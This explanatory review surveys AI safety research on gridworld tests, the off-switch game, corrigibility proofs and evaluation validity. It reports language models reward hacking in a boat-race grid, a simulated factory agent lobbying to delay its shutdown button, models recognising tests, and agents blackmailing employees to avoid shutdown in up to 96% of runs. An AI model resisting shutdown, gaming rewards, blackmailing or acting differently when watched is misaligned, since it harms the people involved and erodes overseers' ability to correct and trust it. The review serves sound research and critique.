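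The grids' lack of evidence about what people want also weakens a stronger claim by Leike and colleagues, that the grids can serve as minimal safety checks because a program that behaves unsafely in a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. That is plausible if the program ignores evidence about what people want, but less plausible if the simple world left that evidence out. Chapman described a similar problem in toy domains that were too hard because they were too simple. Leike and colleagues did warn that tests like these can reveal a safety problem but can never show that an agent has none.

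### Language models on the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the grids to four language models, including GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. The prompts showed the grid and listed the possible moves but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers. Çağatan and Zhao left these out to keep the models from recalling the safe answer from their training text.

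The supervisor grid was built to show agents that behave well only under supervision. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward there and a hidden score of 13.4. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent that crosses the penalty cell once in every episode has an average gap of 15 points between its two scores, because half of its crossings go unpunished. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7, so its low hidden score is not evidence that it behaved well only when supervised.

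A good score can be just as misleading. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length had an excellent hidden score of 41.3 in the off-switch grid, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It moved straight into the cell, and when the cell stopped it, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

In the boat race, the same model completed laps without being told to and had a hidden score of 48.4. The version without long reasoning scored −9.1, which rose to 22.0 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, but adding it closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

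Çağatan and Zhao's training experiment is stronger evidence about reward itself. They took smaller models that did badly on both scores in the boat race and trained them on the visible reward. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) learned to go back and forth over one arrow. It ended with about 22 points of reward and a hidden score near zero, when a score of about 50 was possible. The models found this trick immediately and never tried a complete lap, so training had no better behaviour to reinforce. The gap between the reward and the hidden score was absent before training, so Çağatan and Zhao can attribute it to the training. Toy environments have this advantage over commercial models, whose training outsiders cannot repeat.

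### The off-switch game

A2C had a reason to disable its off switch, since interruptions cost it reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether the human would benefit. It has three options:

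- **Act** without giving the human a chance to intervene.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer** to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the human always decides correctly, the three options have these expected values:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
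- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better than acting by 4 points because the human stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. The robot needs no special instruction to respect the switch, because the human's decision gives it useful information. If the human tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth only 1 point, and the robot would do better to act.

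Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. Above that, the robot acts without asking. More generally, if the robot assigns a probability p above one half to the action being good, it defers only if e is below 1 − p. The human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted on its own judgement. For example, a robot that is 95% sure the action is good will not defer to a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

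Sometimes the robot should not defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also analyse a case that assumes the human is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake and the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions typically unrealistic and drops them. It proves that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

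### When the robot's model is wrong

All these calculations use the robot's own probabilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of what people value can remove its reason to obey. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

To see how this happens with the same numbers, suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but a mistake makes the robot believe the probability is 0.99. The human is wrong 5% of the time.

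| | Acting | Deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the robot's model | 9.8 | 9.4 | act |
| In reality | 2 | 5.5 | defer |

The robot acts and gives up 3.5 points of expected value. The theorem is still true, but this robot doesn't meet its conditions. People are most likely to need an off switch when they have programmed the robot badly, so a guarantee that depends on good programming may fail just when they need it. Carey wants systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

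*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether this kind of deference is desirable or a flaw. It can look like either because, in the game, a robot that overrides a mistaken human does better if its model is right and worse if its model is wrong, and nobody can tell which from the model alone. Making every robot very uncertain does not fully solve this, because too much uncertainty can make a system perform badly, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes.

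### Putting obedience first

An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it does not resist people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues listed five criteria for this in 2015. The agent should:

1. shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. not prevent anybody from pressing it;
3. not press it itself or cause others to press it;
4. build only agents that also obey shutdown commands;
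5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) aims to make an agent corrigible by ranking its values instead of relying on its uncertainty. The agent has five scores, in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher score.

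A simplified version of Nayebi's scheme, with only two of the scores, shows the difference. The agent gets +1 for deferring and −1 for acting without permission. The scheme multiplies this score by 100 and adds the value of the task from the off-switch game. If the human is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 100 + 1 = 101 and acting is worth −100 + 2 = −98. The agent defers, although acting would be better for the task on average. Its obedience no longer depends on what it believes about the action or the human, so the self-driving car would also defer to the toddler.

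Nayebi proves that in a one-round game every optimal agent of this type defers, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, even if the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. Nayebi also proves that if an agent has learned the five scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the size of the errors. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown.

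The result for many rounds has much more demanding conditions. It uses a discount factor γ, so that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. The theorem assumes that each of three safety margins is larger than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights in decreasing order and B is the largest possible value of the task. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. It follows that 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, so γ must be less than 1/9. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that care very little about the future.

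The limit on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because a violation in a late round barely reduces such an agent's discounted reward. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the theorem multiplies the size of the errors by about 1.1 billion, so it gives no useful limit unless the errors are extraordinarily small.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the criteria, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. For agents with the ranked scores, he says the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of estimating each score accurately. That accuracy is still a large assumption, because obedience can be measured badly, just as Carey worried that a model of human values could be badly specified. For instance, Nayebi suggests measuring a language model's deference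 by the probability it gives to a marker that ends its output. A model could give this marker a high probability in training and still interfere with its off switch when acting as an agent.

### A factory that lobbies

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first circulated in 2019) gives another set of proofs and a simulator. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, which earn 2 points each, or ten electric cars, which earn 1 each. People eventually decide against petrol cars and press a button, after which each new petrol car loses the agent 2 points. Without interference, they press it after six steps.

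The agent can also spend part of a step lobbying to delay the decision. It then builds only nine petrol cars and loses 2 points, but a full step of delay gains it 10, because a step of petrol production earns 20 points and a step of electric production earns 10. In the simulations, an agent with any power to lobby uses it to delay the button. If each round of lobbying delays the button by more than one step, people never get to press it. The agent always obeys the button, but it violates the second criterion because it tries to prevent people from pressing the button.

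Changing the rewards can remove the incentive to lobby, but only if the designer gets them exactly right. If electric cars earn 2 points each after the button is pressed, the agent doesn't lobby. If they earn less, it lobbies for a later press, and if they earn more, for an earlier one. Holtman builds on Stuart Armstrong's idea of having the agent calculate the right compensation at the moment of the press, so that it gains nothing by changing the time. He proves that his design meets all five criteria, and a sixth of his own, in a large class of "non-hostile" universes.

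Holtman describes the result as a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents. In an online discussion, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that this sounds like a claim about how real machines would behave. He thought "corrigible" in the paper meant a formal property that may match corrigible behaviour only in certain situations. He asked how an advanced agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. He also objected to calling the simulated agent superintelligent, because the program computes the best actions in a toy environment. Turner's own work distinguishes formal and ordinary meanings by using "POWER" for a quantity he has defined and "power" for the ordinary idea.

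Holtman replied that mathematicians commonly give an ordinary word a technical meaning, and that he had taken his meaning from the 2015 criteria. He said he had stated the limits of his proofs and was offering a lower risk of failure, not perfect safety. He added that existing systems routinely recognise simple signals such as a stop button. He had defined "superintelligent" as perfectly adapted to the agent's own universe, and meant the definition to be provocative. Turner acknowledged that he had read only about six pages and was not judging the whole paper.

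Holtman is right that a definition needs no defence inside a proof. Turner's objection applies when somebody uses the theorem to predict what a real machine will do, because that prediction requires evidence that the definition captures what people want from a corrigible machine. Holtman's later work supports Turner's objection by describing an agent that provably meets all the criteria but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

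### Answering and acting

Researchers often test language models without an environment. They describe a situation in words, ask the model what it would do or which of several actions is right, and treat the answers as a measure of its safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests lack construct validity.

One of their examples concerns a model at an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a short text that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An agent in that position would receive a stream of office messages about lunch, fire safety and a rival's product, with the replacement mentioned in one cheerful email. Nobody would mention copying. To copy itself, the agent would have to notice the email, see what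 it implied and carry out a series of steps, each of which might look harmless.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model answering a question and an agent built on the same model: what it receives, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information. They cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. These experiments directly support their view, but some of their other evidence is weaker because it concerns capability. For example, access to tools raised a model's accuracy on one test from 3.9% to 27.3%, but being more capable does not necessarily make an agent less willing to behave well. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

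A gridworld avoids part of this problem because the agent acts and a program records what it does. But the agent's inputs are as short and tidy as questionnaire items, and they often contain nothing important besides the goal and an opportunity to misbehave.

### Chimpanzees and tests that look like tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers in that field relied heavily on anecdotes and were too ready to see human abilities in the animals. For example, a chimpanzee named Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, but the anecdote can't show whether she was inventing a name for the swan or signing separately for the water and the bird.

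Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on striking single examples, missing control conditions and language that assumes a motive. The model that walked into the interruption cell shows why these weaknesses matter, because someone who saw only its score might have said that it accepted human control.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. This shows that a model can often recognise a test when asked, but not that it changes its behaviour as a result. To find out whether it does,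 experimenters would have to keep the task the same and vary only the signs of a test, as the supervisor grid varies the presence of its supervisor.

Experimenters also cannot assume that a test affects only the test world, because in 2026 some supposedly isolated test environments turned out not to be.

### In defence of contrived cases

A contrived case can still prove that a failure is possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which agents built on models from all the leading developers blackmailed employees of a fictional company to avoid shutdown, in up to 96% of runs, although the users' requests were harmless. The result refutes the claim that these models would never do this unless a user asked for something harmful. The 96% figure is a rate for that scenario, not an estimate of how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use.

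A rare failure can also matter if a system is widely used. If one task in a million resembled the contrived case, such tasks would come up a hundred times a day in a service that handled a hundred million tasks daily. A developer who knows the failure is possible can look for it and try to prevent it.

The defence supports claims about what the agents did better than claims about why they did it. Like a how-possibly explanation, "to avoid shutdown" is only one possible account of the blackmail. The agents might instead have been following the cues of a dramatic story. Experimenters can test whether the threat of shutdown caused the blackmail by running the same scenario without the threat. If the blackmail continues at the same rate, the threat was not the cause.
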